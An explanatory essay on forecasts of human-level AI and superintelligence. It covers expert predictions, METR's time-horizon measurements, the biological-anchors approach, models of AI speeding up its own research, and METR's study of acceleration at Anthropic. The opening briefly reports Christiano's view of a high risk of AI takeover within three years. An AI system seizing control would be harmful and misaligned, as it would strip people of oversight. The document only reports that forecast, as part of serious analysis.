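By November, Hinton was talking about a few years. The AI Safety Foundation held the annual lectures named after him in Toronto on 9–11 November (*The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*, 2026). He conceded there that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed (Field, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). The main speaker was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop a way to train AI models using people's ratings of their answers. Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and meaningful risk within six to twelve months.

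Hinton said he had been saying that AI might become smarter than people within the next ten years, and then heard Christiano say it could happen within 18 months. He called this terrifying, according to Știrile ProTV's *„Nașul inteligenței artificiale" avertizează*, a Romanian report based on *The Telegraph*. Hinton repeated his warning to the European Union's heads of government in Dublin on 13 November. Afterwards, they called for Europe to adopt AI faster while controlling its risks, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe veut saisir le "tournant" de l'IA* (2026).

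He gave a similar explanation on the American television programme *Firing Line*, which the Chinese news site 观察者网 translated in *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). He had thought superintelligence was 10 or 20 years away, but people inside the big technology companies had told him they feared it would come in the next few years.

So Hinton's latest date comes largely from other people. He is well placed to judge their claims, and his believing them is some evidence that they are right. But for a reader who has already taken account of Christiano and the company insiders, Hinton's November view is not a further independent forecast. Christiano was also speaking about the risk of a takeover, and a person can see a high risk within three years while putting the median date for superintelligence later.

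### Why so many people choose this distance

Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that twenty years is a convenient forecast because it is soon enough to interest an audience but leaves time for several breakthroughs that nobody can yet describe. He added that twenty years may be about as long as a typical forecaster has left to work, so she risks little by being wrong.

How well people know a job may also affect when they expect AI to do it. In the 2016 survey, researchers expected a machine to write a *New York Times* bestseller in 26 years and to do AI research in about 80 years. Slate Star Codex suggests that they knew the difficulties of their own work in much more detail than those of a novelist's. If so, people underestimate the difficulty of jobs they have never done. Thinking about "human-level AI" as a whole mostly means thinking about such jobs, so people might predict an earlier date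 for it than for specific occupations.

Critics often joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away, as if a receding date proved that the forecasters knew nothing. But a date can recede for a respectable reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks that AI has the same chance of arriving every year, and that the median wait is *T* = 30 years. In 2010 she says 2040. By 2020 nothing has arrived. The chance that she must wait at least another *t* years, given that *s* years have already passed, is

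0.5^((*s*+*t*)/*T*) / 0.5^(*s*/*T*) = 0.5^(*t*/*T*).

The years already spent waiting, *s*, cancel out, so her median is 30 years away again. She now says 2050, and she has made no mistake. People waiting for a rare earthquake are in the same position.

This defence works only for someone who thinks AI's arrival is a matter of luck. If she thinks researchers are completing a series of steps, each completed step should bring her predicted date closer, and a decade without one should push it back by more than ten years. If she still predicts AI in twenty years after decades with progress and decades without it, that suggests she isn't using the evidence.

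### A database of old predictions

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested this in 2012. Armstrong worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Sotala at the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organization. They used a collection of 257 published statements about the future of AI, going back to 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI.

More than a third of the 95 forecasts put AI 15 to 25 years away. The forecasts span six decades, and people who said "twenty years" in 1965, 1985 and 2005 were predicting 1985, 2005 and 2025. At most one of those dates could be right. Armstrong and Sotala also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, and found little support for it in the forecasters' ages.

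The study became better known for another finding, that experts' dates looked just like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later showed that this came from a mistake. The spreadsheet didn't record whether forecasters were experts. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each forecaster arrived at the date, including whether the forecast relied on expert authority. They acknowledged the error. Their data doesn't show that AI researchers know no more than journalists about when AI will arrive, although people still cite the study for that claim.

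The clustering does not depend on that column, so the correction does not affect it. However, these were statements that people chose to publish, and someone who expects human-level AI in two hundred years has little reason to write an article about it. Surveys partly avoid this problem by asking everyone on a list, which may be why their medians were further away, at 27 to 45 years, until 2023.

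### Forecasts that were too early

The most famous failed prediction is from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won a Nobel Prize in economics. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work that a person can do. In 1985 they could do very little of it. A few years before his 1965 prediction, he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took about forty years for a computer to beat the world champion, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997.

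In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and hire radiologists. Hinton has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the reading of images. Software did become good at that in many cases, but radiologists also decide which scans to take, talk to other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and his prediction overlooked this work.

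More recent examples come from the heads of companies. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* notes that Elon Musk expected AI more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. At that point, no system could beat the best people across the whole range of intellectual work. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, predicted AI better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and that deadline has not yet passed.

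These misses should make people suspicious of confident early dates, but they are much weaker evidence against giving an early date a small chance. The 2016 survey put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2025 at 10%, and it didn't arrive. The survey had therefore given the actual outcome a probability of 0.90, while someone who had said 1% had given it 0.99. The ratio is 1.1, so the outcome is only slight evidence for the 1% forecast over the survey's. Someone who had been 80% sure of AI by 2025 had given the outcome a probability of 0.20, and the ratio between the 1% forecast and that one is almost five.

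### Forecasts that were too late

Since about 2020, AI has often reached milestones earlier than forecast, mostly on specific tasks. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey expected machines to write good high-school essays in about ten years, or around 2026, but students were handing in essays by ChatGPT before the middle of 2023. The respondents expected poker to take four years, which was about right or slightly too long, since a program beat leading professionals in two-player games in 2017 and another did so at six-player tables in 2019.

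The survey's question about the board game Go concerned how efficiently a machine learns. It asked when a machine could beat the best players after training on only as many games as they had played, and the researchers put that many years away. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the survey went out, but it had played vastly more games than any human could. People often misread the question and list the forecast among the survey's failures because of that match.

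The 2016 list was too optimistic about at least one milestone. Respondents expected machines to master the video game Angry Birds in three years, sooner than anything else on the list. When AI Impacts asked again in 2023, researchers still put this in the future.

A clearer case of excessive caution involves the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records, when AI would win a gold medal there. Gizmodo reports that the experts said 2030 and the superforecasters said 2035. A Google system reached the gold standard in July 2025, about five years earlier than the experts had predicted and ten years earlier than the superforecasters had.

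The institute's 2026 panel came close to repeating it. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked panellists to forecast the longest software task that an AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measuring tasks by how long they take a skilled person. The record at the start was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of December, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a new Anthropic model to its results at 3 hours and 6 minutes. About five-sixths of the increase that the experts had expected over eight months had happened in under three weeks, and the Forecasting Research Institute made a similar point. The panel had expected much steadier progress, although the result was still below the experts' median forecast and one model can score unusually well on a test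 of this kind.

Panel members have been slow to change their wider views. In the summer of 2025 and again in the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 264 experts and superforecasters to rate how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Nearly three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by a point or less. Another 15% raised it by more than a point, and 11% lowered it by more than a point despite nine months of fast progress in AI.

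### Two running scorecards

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who once ran MIT's AI laboratory and co-founded the robot maker iRobot, reviews his old predictions every year, which most forecasters never do. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to score them each New Year's Day until 2050. He wanted to show how much people overpromise about technology, and self-driving cars have been a good example. Driverless taxis reached paying customers much later, and in far fewer places, than the car industry was promising in 2017.

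But the way Brooks writes his predictions favours caution. For many of them, he gives a year before which the event will not happen. For example, he expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He is wrong only if one appears earlier, and he is right whether it appears in 2048 or 2300. Such predictions look accurate whenever progress is slow, and nobody can tell whether they were much too pessimistic until an event happens early. Many also depend on vehicles, factories and regulators, so they are better evidence about how quickly machines spread through the physical world than about how soon an AI will match people at intellectual work.

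The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* forecasts much earlier dates. Early in 2026, the group compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. The measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed, while most of the non-numerical predictions were roughly on track. If everything after the scenario's publication in April 2025 ran at 65% speed, the events it sets at the end of 2027 would happen around the middle of 2029. That is a real miss, but it is small compared with the gap between most other forecasts and the dates in this scenario, which many readers had dismissed as science fiction.

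By November 2026 the forecasters were moving their dates earlier, because progress had been faster than their model predicted. Someone who read the grading in the spring might have expected them to keep moving the dates later.

### What to do with a mixed record

AI forecasts have been wrong in both directions, so no single rule corrects them all. The dates given by Simon and for the replacement of radiologists were too early, but in 2022 experts expected AI to win the Olympiad medal in 2030, five years later than it did. Adding two decades to their date would have increased the error to twenty-five years. Assuming instead that AI always arrives sooner than experts think would have led hospitals to close radiology departments they still needed.

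The forecasts that were too early were mostly about whole jobs, or everything a person can do, while those that were too late were mostly about single tasks with a result that someone could mark, such as an essay or a set of mathematics problems. Forecasts of human-level AI are of the first kind, which is a reason for some caution about the earliest dates. It is only a limited reason, because these examples are the ones people remember, and nobody has drawn a fair sample of forecasts about AI. Automated AI research, the first milestone that many forecasters now care about, lies somewhere between the two kinds, because a machine can check much of the work but not all of it.

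The size of the errors is more useful than their direction. Simon and Newell predicted ten years for chess, but it took about forty, four times as long. The experts predicted eight years for the Olympiad, but it took three, less than half as long. If the 2026 panel's estimate of 24 years is off by similar proportions, AGI could arrive anywhere from about 2035 to about 2120. Two cases are too few to establish a reliable margin of error, and a forecaster with good evidence about current systems may do better. But the history of forecasting is not grounds for ruling out the 2030s, so anyone who wants to rule them out needs an argument about AI itself.

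## Forecasts that extend a measured trend

Some forecasters take a quantity that has grown steadily, extend the trend, and work out when it will reach the level needed to match human ability. They have mainly used the computing power available for training AI and, since 2025, the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on computing power is a 2020 draft report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. She forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so she used estimates from biology, which she called biological anchors.

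The smallest anchor was the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does about 10^15 operations a second, and growing up takes about 10^9 seconds (some thirty years), the total is 10^24 operations. The largest was the computation that all nervous systems performed over evolutionary history, which she put at about 10^41 operations. She gave most of the weight to figures in between, which were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain.

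Cotra then projected how cheap computation would become, how much improved algorithms would reduce the amount needed, and how much the richest project would spend on it. Each anchor becomes affordable in a different year. She weighted the anchors by plausibility and got a spread of dates with a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved the median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think a system able to automate AI research would be enough.

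The main objection came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety. He argued in 2021 that brains and computers use resources so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would have predicted that human-level AI would arrive in the year engineers could first supply a computer with 20 watts. The anchors also span seventeen powers of ten, so the median depends heavily on the weight given to each anchor.

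Another drawback is that the method measures the inputs to AI, not its capabilities, so an impressive new model doesn't change any of the anchors. Cotra now works at METR, whose best-known measure tracks what AI systems can do.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR published its time-horizon measure in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

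METR first collects software tasks and times skilled people doing them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that the original collection combined three sets of tasks because no single set was both easy enough for the models of 2019 and hard enough for those of 2025. One set has 66 tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds. Another has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* describes one of the longest tasks, writing code that matches payments from different time zones and in different currencies without processing any twice. Human experts took 23 hours and 37 minutes on average.

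METR then runs a model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, and, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the team fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply success falls with length. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at *h* / 4^(1/*β*).

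METR plots each model's horizon against its release date. The vertical axis is logarithmic, so a straight line means that the horizon doubles at regular intervals.

A model with a 16-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take a person 16 hours. The model itself may finish or fail within minutes.

The horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, at 16 hours or more, and its 80% horizon at 3 hours and 6 minutes. If we take 16 hours as exact, *β* is about 0.85, and the same curve gives a 95% horizon of half an hour and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data at 95% or 99%. *Where's my ten minute AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that requiring higher reliability can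 shrink a one-hour horizon more than tenfold.

They are right about the level, but it affects the date less than one might expect. If the curve keeps its shape as *h* grows, the 99% horizon doubles as often as the 50% horizon and stays about eight doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of just over two and a half years.

### The doubling time and the latest measurements

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), which revised the measure, restates the original finding that the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a rate of 3.3 times per year. In the revised data, the horizon for models since 2024 doubled every 89 days, a rate of about 17 times per year.

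Other estimates of the recent trend are a little slower. In April the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland had shortened theirs from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, gives a reason to expect the older pace to return. Companies could very quickly increase spending on reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error, while it was a small part of their budgets, but they can't keep doing so once it is a large part.

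The slower pace had not returned by November. METR's next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from the technology publication *The Information* that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

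This roughly fits the earlier figures. GPT-6 Astra came out about six months after Mythos Preview's 16-hour result. Doubling every four months would have raised 16 hours to 45 in that time, and doubling every seven months would have raised it to 29. The comparison is only approximate because 16 hours was a minimum and METR had added longer tasks in between.

Cotra forecast this same number in January 2026, when the record was about five hours. She guessed 24 hours for the end of the year and put only a 20% chance on anything above about 40 hours, or a working week. By early March, after METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

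### Extending the line

If a horizon starts at *h*₀ and doubles every *D* months, it reaches a target *H* after

*D* × log₂(*H*/*h*₀) months.

A working month is about 167 hours, so reaching it from 16 hours takes about 3.4 doublings (log₂(167/16)). Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes about seven.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours to a working month | From 16 hours to a working year |
|---|---|---|
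| 89 days | 10 months | 20 months |
| 4 months | 13.5 months | 28 months |
| 7 months | 24 months | 49 months |

If the measured trends continue from spring 2026, AI would succeed at month-long software tasks half the time by early 2027 on the fastest trend and by spring 2028 on the slowest. It would reach the same success rate on year-long tasks between about the end of 2027 and 2030.

Few people surveyed in the spring expected progress this fast. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when a model would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecast was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters and 2037 among the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, it would pass eight hours in the autumn of 2027. The experts therefore either expected a marked slowdown or doubted that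 the trend would continue at all.

Choosing a target is harder. One possible milestone is the Automated Coder, which could replace a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo used to think it required an 80% horizon of three years, but he cut that to one year after seeing Opus 4.6. The change removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months if the horizon doubles every four months, so a forecaster can be quite wrong about the target without changing the forecast date much.

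But Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that they don't know which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. If engineers also do work that is different in kind from METR's tasks, such as deciding what to build, an AI could have a ten-year horizon on METR's tasks and still not replace the engineers.

Forecasters also disagree about whether the line should be straight. Someone who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so each doubling might require less new skill than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon would then double infinitely many times, and so become infinite, within 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months. A bend too small to detect in the present data can therefore change the forecast enormously.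 Lifland and his co-authors count this among the method's "huge weaknesses", and in August they added forecasts from other kinds of data.

### What METR's tasks leave out

The measure was least certain for the newest models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that most of the tasks behind the original calculation took people eight hours or less. The January revision had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. If those estimates are too long, recent models look better than they are, and the trend since 2024 looks steeper than it is.

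Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the collection and failed too few to show the limit of its ability. Its 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 3.6 doublings above the bottom, more than a year of progress at the recent pace. David Rein of METR warned that such estimates are very noisy (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). METR's November update added longer tasks, which should help if the human completion times are reliable.

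Critics also doubt METR's human completion times. The forum post on ten-minute AGI notes that METR's pay scheme rewarded people for guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to tasks where they expected to earn more. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its staff's peers. He concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

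That goes too far, because one fixed procedure, applied to models released six years apart, shows a huge and fairly regular improvement, and unreliable human completion times can't have produced most of it. Witkin's objection to the kind of task is stronger. He quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real work. A computer can score every task automatically, which rules out most questions of taste. No task involves dealing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and very few penalize a single mistake.

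In November METR tested some of the missing kind of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results come from one round of tests, so they can't show a trend. A score of zero is especially hard to extrapolate from because it doesn't show whether the models came close.

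### Naam's figures from inside the companies

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, published on the day of METR's update, Naam set out the company data he uses to reject the trend lines. His figures are the most serious challenge so far to forecasts based on time horizons, because they concern AI research, which the early forecasts expect AI to take over first.

Naam calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on real tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. Benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, or roughly six and nine hours. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates real task lengths by a factor of more than 100. He also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend line would imply.

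His OpenAI data come from two company publications. The September one, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task that researchers gave to coding agents would have taken a person, and to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The analysis left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

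The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for work that agents did on their own. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Rates also varied by type of task, and a single time horizon for "AI research" averages over these differences. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

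Naam adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. The adjustment favours AI and so works against his case. His Google figure is less informative because it comes from a chart in the Gemini Argon model's announcement that covers a single period, so it can't show a trend.

The six and nine hours on the other side of his comparison are less certain. They are converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score that combines many benchmarks, using a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. METR's direct measurement for Mythos Preview, 3 hours and 6 minutes, is only about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes, though that model is older than the ones OpenAI's researchers were using in October.

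Some of the remaining gap arises because METR times capable programmers who are new to the problem, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster, as Naam acknowledges. Dividing his ratios of 33 and 41 by ten leaves a factor of three or four, or about two doublings. The full tenfold correction may be too large, since it is an upper estimate and nobody has checked how well OpenAI's classifier estimates human times.

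A constant gap would only delay the forecasts. A 33-fold gap equals five doublings, or 20 months if each doubling takes four months, and Naam points out that a hundredfold gap equals only about seven doublings. His claim about slow growth therefore matters more than his claim about the level.

OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. The table places the two groups of tasks at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoints of their ranges on a logarithmic scale, and fits METR's curve through those two points.

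| Estimate from OpenAI's success rates | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At an 80% success rate, the data support Naam, with nearly the same October figure and very slow growth. At 50%, they show a doubling time not much longer than METR's. If these trends continue, AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month in 2029 at 50% success, and in about 2041 at 80%.

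The 80% trend is sensitive to small changes in the data, though. Both groups consist of tasks that take hours, so the 16-minute estimate depends on extending the curve far below the task lengths tested. If October's success rate on the longer tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes, with a doubling time of under eight months, and would be forecast to reach a working month in 2032. The 50% horizon would barely have changed.

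Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate, a problem that no curve can fix. Success rates rise without any gain in ability if researchers learn what agents are good at, and they understate the gain if researchers hand over harder work as agents improve. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks, but those tasks are cleaner than real ones.

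Richard Hanania, a commentator who sees AI as a normal technology, presents one of Naam's charts with approval in *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, but his endorsement doesn't add a second measurement. Naam acknowledges that the *AI 2027* team had already said benchmark times and real times might differ greatly. This caveat answers the charge that the team was naive, but it doesn't explain slow growth.

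A fairly simple study could settle much of this. A company could draw a random sample of the tasks its researchers gave to agents in one month, including the vague ones, and time other researchers who know the code as they do them. Each new model would then attempt the same tasks, and reviewers who don't know whose work they are marking would decide whether it is usable. If the horizon on those tasks doubled every four or five months, the advances forecast from METR's trend line would arrive a year or two late. If it doubled every nineteen months, models wouldn't be able to do month-long research tasks until the 2040s, unless AI speeds up the research that improves it.

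## Forecasts in which AI speeds up AI research

The forecasters with the earliest dates expect AI to speed up the research that improves it. The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century. No one did, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

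If Good is right, the wait between human-level AI and superintelligence could be far shorter than decades. Most of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed thought vastly better machines would probably arrive within thirty years of HLMI but probably not within two. A wait of decades makes sense if people keep doing the research, but a company whose AI does research as well as its best staff can run many copies day and night, and can upgrade them all when one finds an improvement. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated research achieves in months what would take many years at the current rate.

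Forecasters now usually assume that the process can start at an earlier stage of AI development than Good did. An AI that is excellent at AI research and mediocre at everything else would be enough to start it, which is why they pay so much attention to the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).

Good's argument shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better or how soon. The improvements could continue forever and still add up to a limited total, just as a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on never add up to more than one.

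### When the process accelerates

A small model shows what has to be true for an explosion. Let *A* be the ability of AI systems, measured by how much research they can do in a year, and let *Q* be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

*A* = *Q*^*r*,

where *r* measures the returns to research. Once AI does the research, the effort added each year is proportional to ability:

d*Q*/d*t* = *cA* = *cQ*^*r*, where *c* is a constant.

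The proportional growth rate of *Q* is then *cQ*^(*r*−1), and that of *A* is *r* times as large. For *A* to double, *Q* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), which multiplies both growth rates by 2^((*r*−1)/*r*). So each doubling of ability takes

2^((1−*r*)/*r*)

times as long as the one before.

| Returns to research, *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings if the first takes one year |
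|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 25 years |
| 1 | 1.00 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 years |

At *r* = 1.2, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into 9.2 years. Ability can't become infinite, so some limit missing from the model must take over before then. At *r* = 0.8, ability keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate keeps falling.

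The value of *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how soon dramatic gains arrive depends just as much on the initial speed. If the first doubling takes a month instead of a year, ten doublings take about six months at *r* = 1.2 and about two years at *r* = 0.8. Progress could therefore produce a thousandfold gain in two years even while steadily slowing down.

The most important omission is computing power. AI researchers learn a great deal from training experimental models, which takes chips and time as well as ideas. With computing power included, the effort added each year is proportional to *A*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *C* is the computing power available for experiments and *a*, between 0 and 1, is the weight of thinking relative to computing. If *C* stays fixed, progress accelerates only when *r* × *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.2 and *a* = 0.5, each doubling takes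 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. Companies do keep buying chips, but the long-run pace then depends on how fast factories can make them.

People who expect an intelligence explosion reply that better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Better researchers also waste fewer experiments because they can judge which ideas are worth trying, a skill forecasters call "research taste".

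The model also assumes that AI does all the research. If AI did 90% of the work instantly and people did the other 10% at their old speed, research would go only ten times faster. And *r* will probably fall, rather than stay constant, as researchers use up the easy improvements.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (July 2026), Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham of METR discuss a formal model of these effects, including whether the feedback could be strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself. If *r* × *a* is below 1, AI assistance could double the pace of progress and the gain could still fade once the supply of chips stopped growing, so a measured doubling doesn't prove that an explosion has begun.

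### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, makes the most detailed philosophical case against Good in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He disputes the claim that AI ability will grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to make machines far more capable than people. He says such growth would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires very good evidence, which he doesn't find in the arguments of Bostrom or the philosopher David Chalmers.

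Thorstad's main positive argument is that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips are a standard example. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues calculated that keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Thorstad expects the same pattern in AI research. He adds that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, and that physical limits and the cost of energy and hardware will eventually stop any exponential trend.

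The chip figures support his argument less than they seem to. Transistor counts grew by roughly 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7% a year. In the model above, steady growth at those rates means *r* is about 35/7, or 5, far more than an explosion needs. Returns to chip research did diminish, in that each doubling took more work than the last. But if chips had been able to do research in proportion to their transistors, the research added by each doubling would have more than made up for the extra difficulty.

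Thorstad replies that doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not make it twice as good at research. He points to tasks such as chess and weather forecasting, where exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement. If research ability also rises by the same amount each time some technical measure doubles, even very fast technical progress does little to speed up further research.

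The argument therefore depends on how much more research a company gets from a better AI, and we can't work that out from examples in chess. A small gain in judgement may save months of useless experiments, or it may hardly matter if researchers mostly wait for results. The analogy with chess is also weaker because a company can run many copies of an AI. If the AI costs half as much to run, the company can run twice as many copies for the same money and do twice as much research, even though each copy is no cleverer.

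Thorstad's objections are strong against growth that accelerates until machines are thousands of times more able than people, but current forecasts depend on a smaller explosion. Going from SAR to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) might take only a few years' worth of progress at the recent pace. Even with falling returns, research could make that much progress quickly if it started fast enough, as the two-year case at *r* = 0.8 shows.

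### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until November 2026, most evidence on whether AI was speeding up AI research came from the AI companies themselves. That month METR, the evaluation group behind the time-horizon measure, published findings from a study inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 key employees and studied internal data, including training computation, headcount, spending on AI agents and benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

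METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The clearest public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the findings that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in thezvi, Anthropic's scores on the index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

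The unreleased models matter to this result. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at the release of Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Three of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had itself published an estimate of 1.7 in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models.

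METR is much less sure of the figure than the confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case the early growth rate was probably too low as well and 1.9 overstates the change. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores may be the misleading ones. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell which explanation is right, and any date calculated from the result depends heavily on the answer.

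### How much of it is due to AI?

Before METR's assessment, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos Preview might have improved so much because Anthropic trained it with an unusually large amount of computation. In that case, progress would have slowed again once spending returned to its trend. METR, which saw the training data, said it was confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration.

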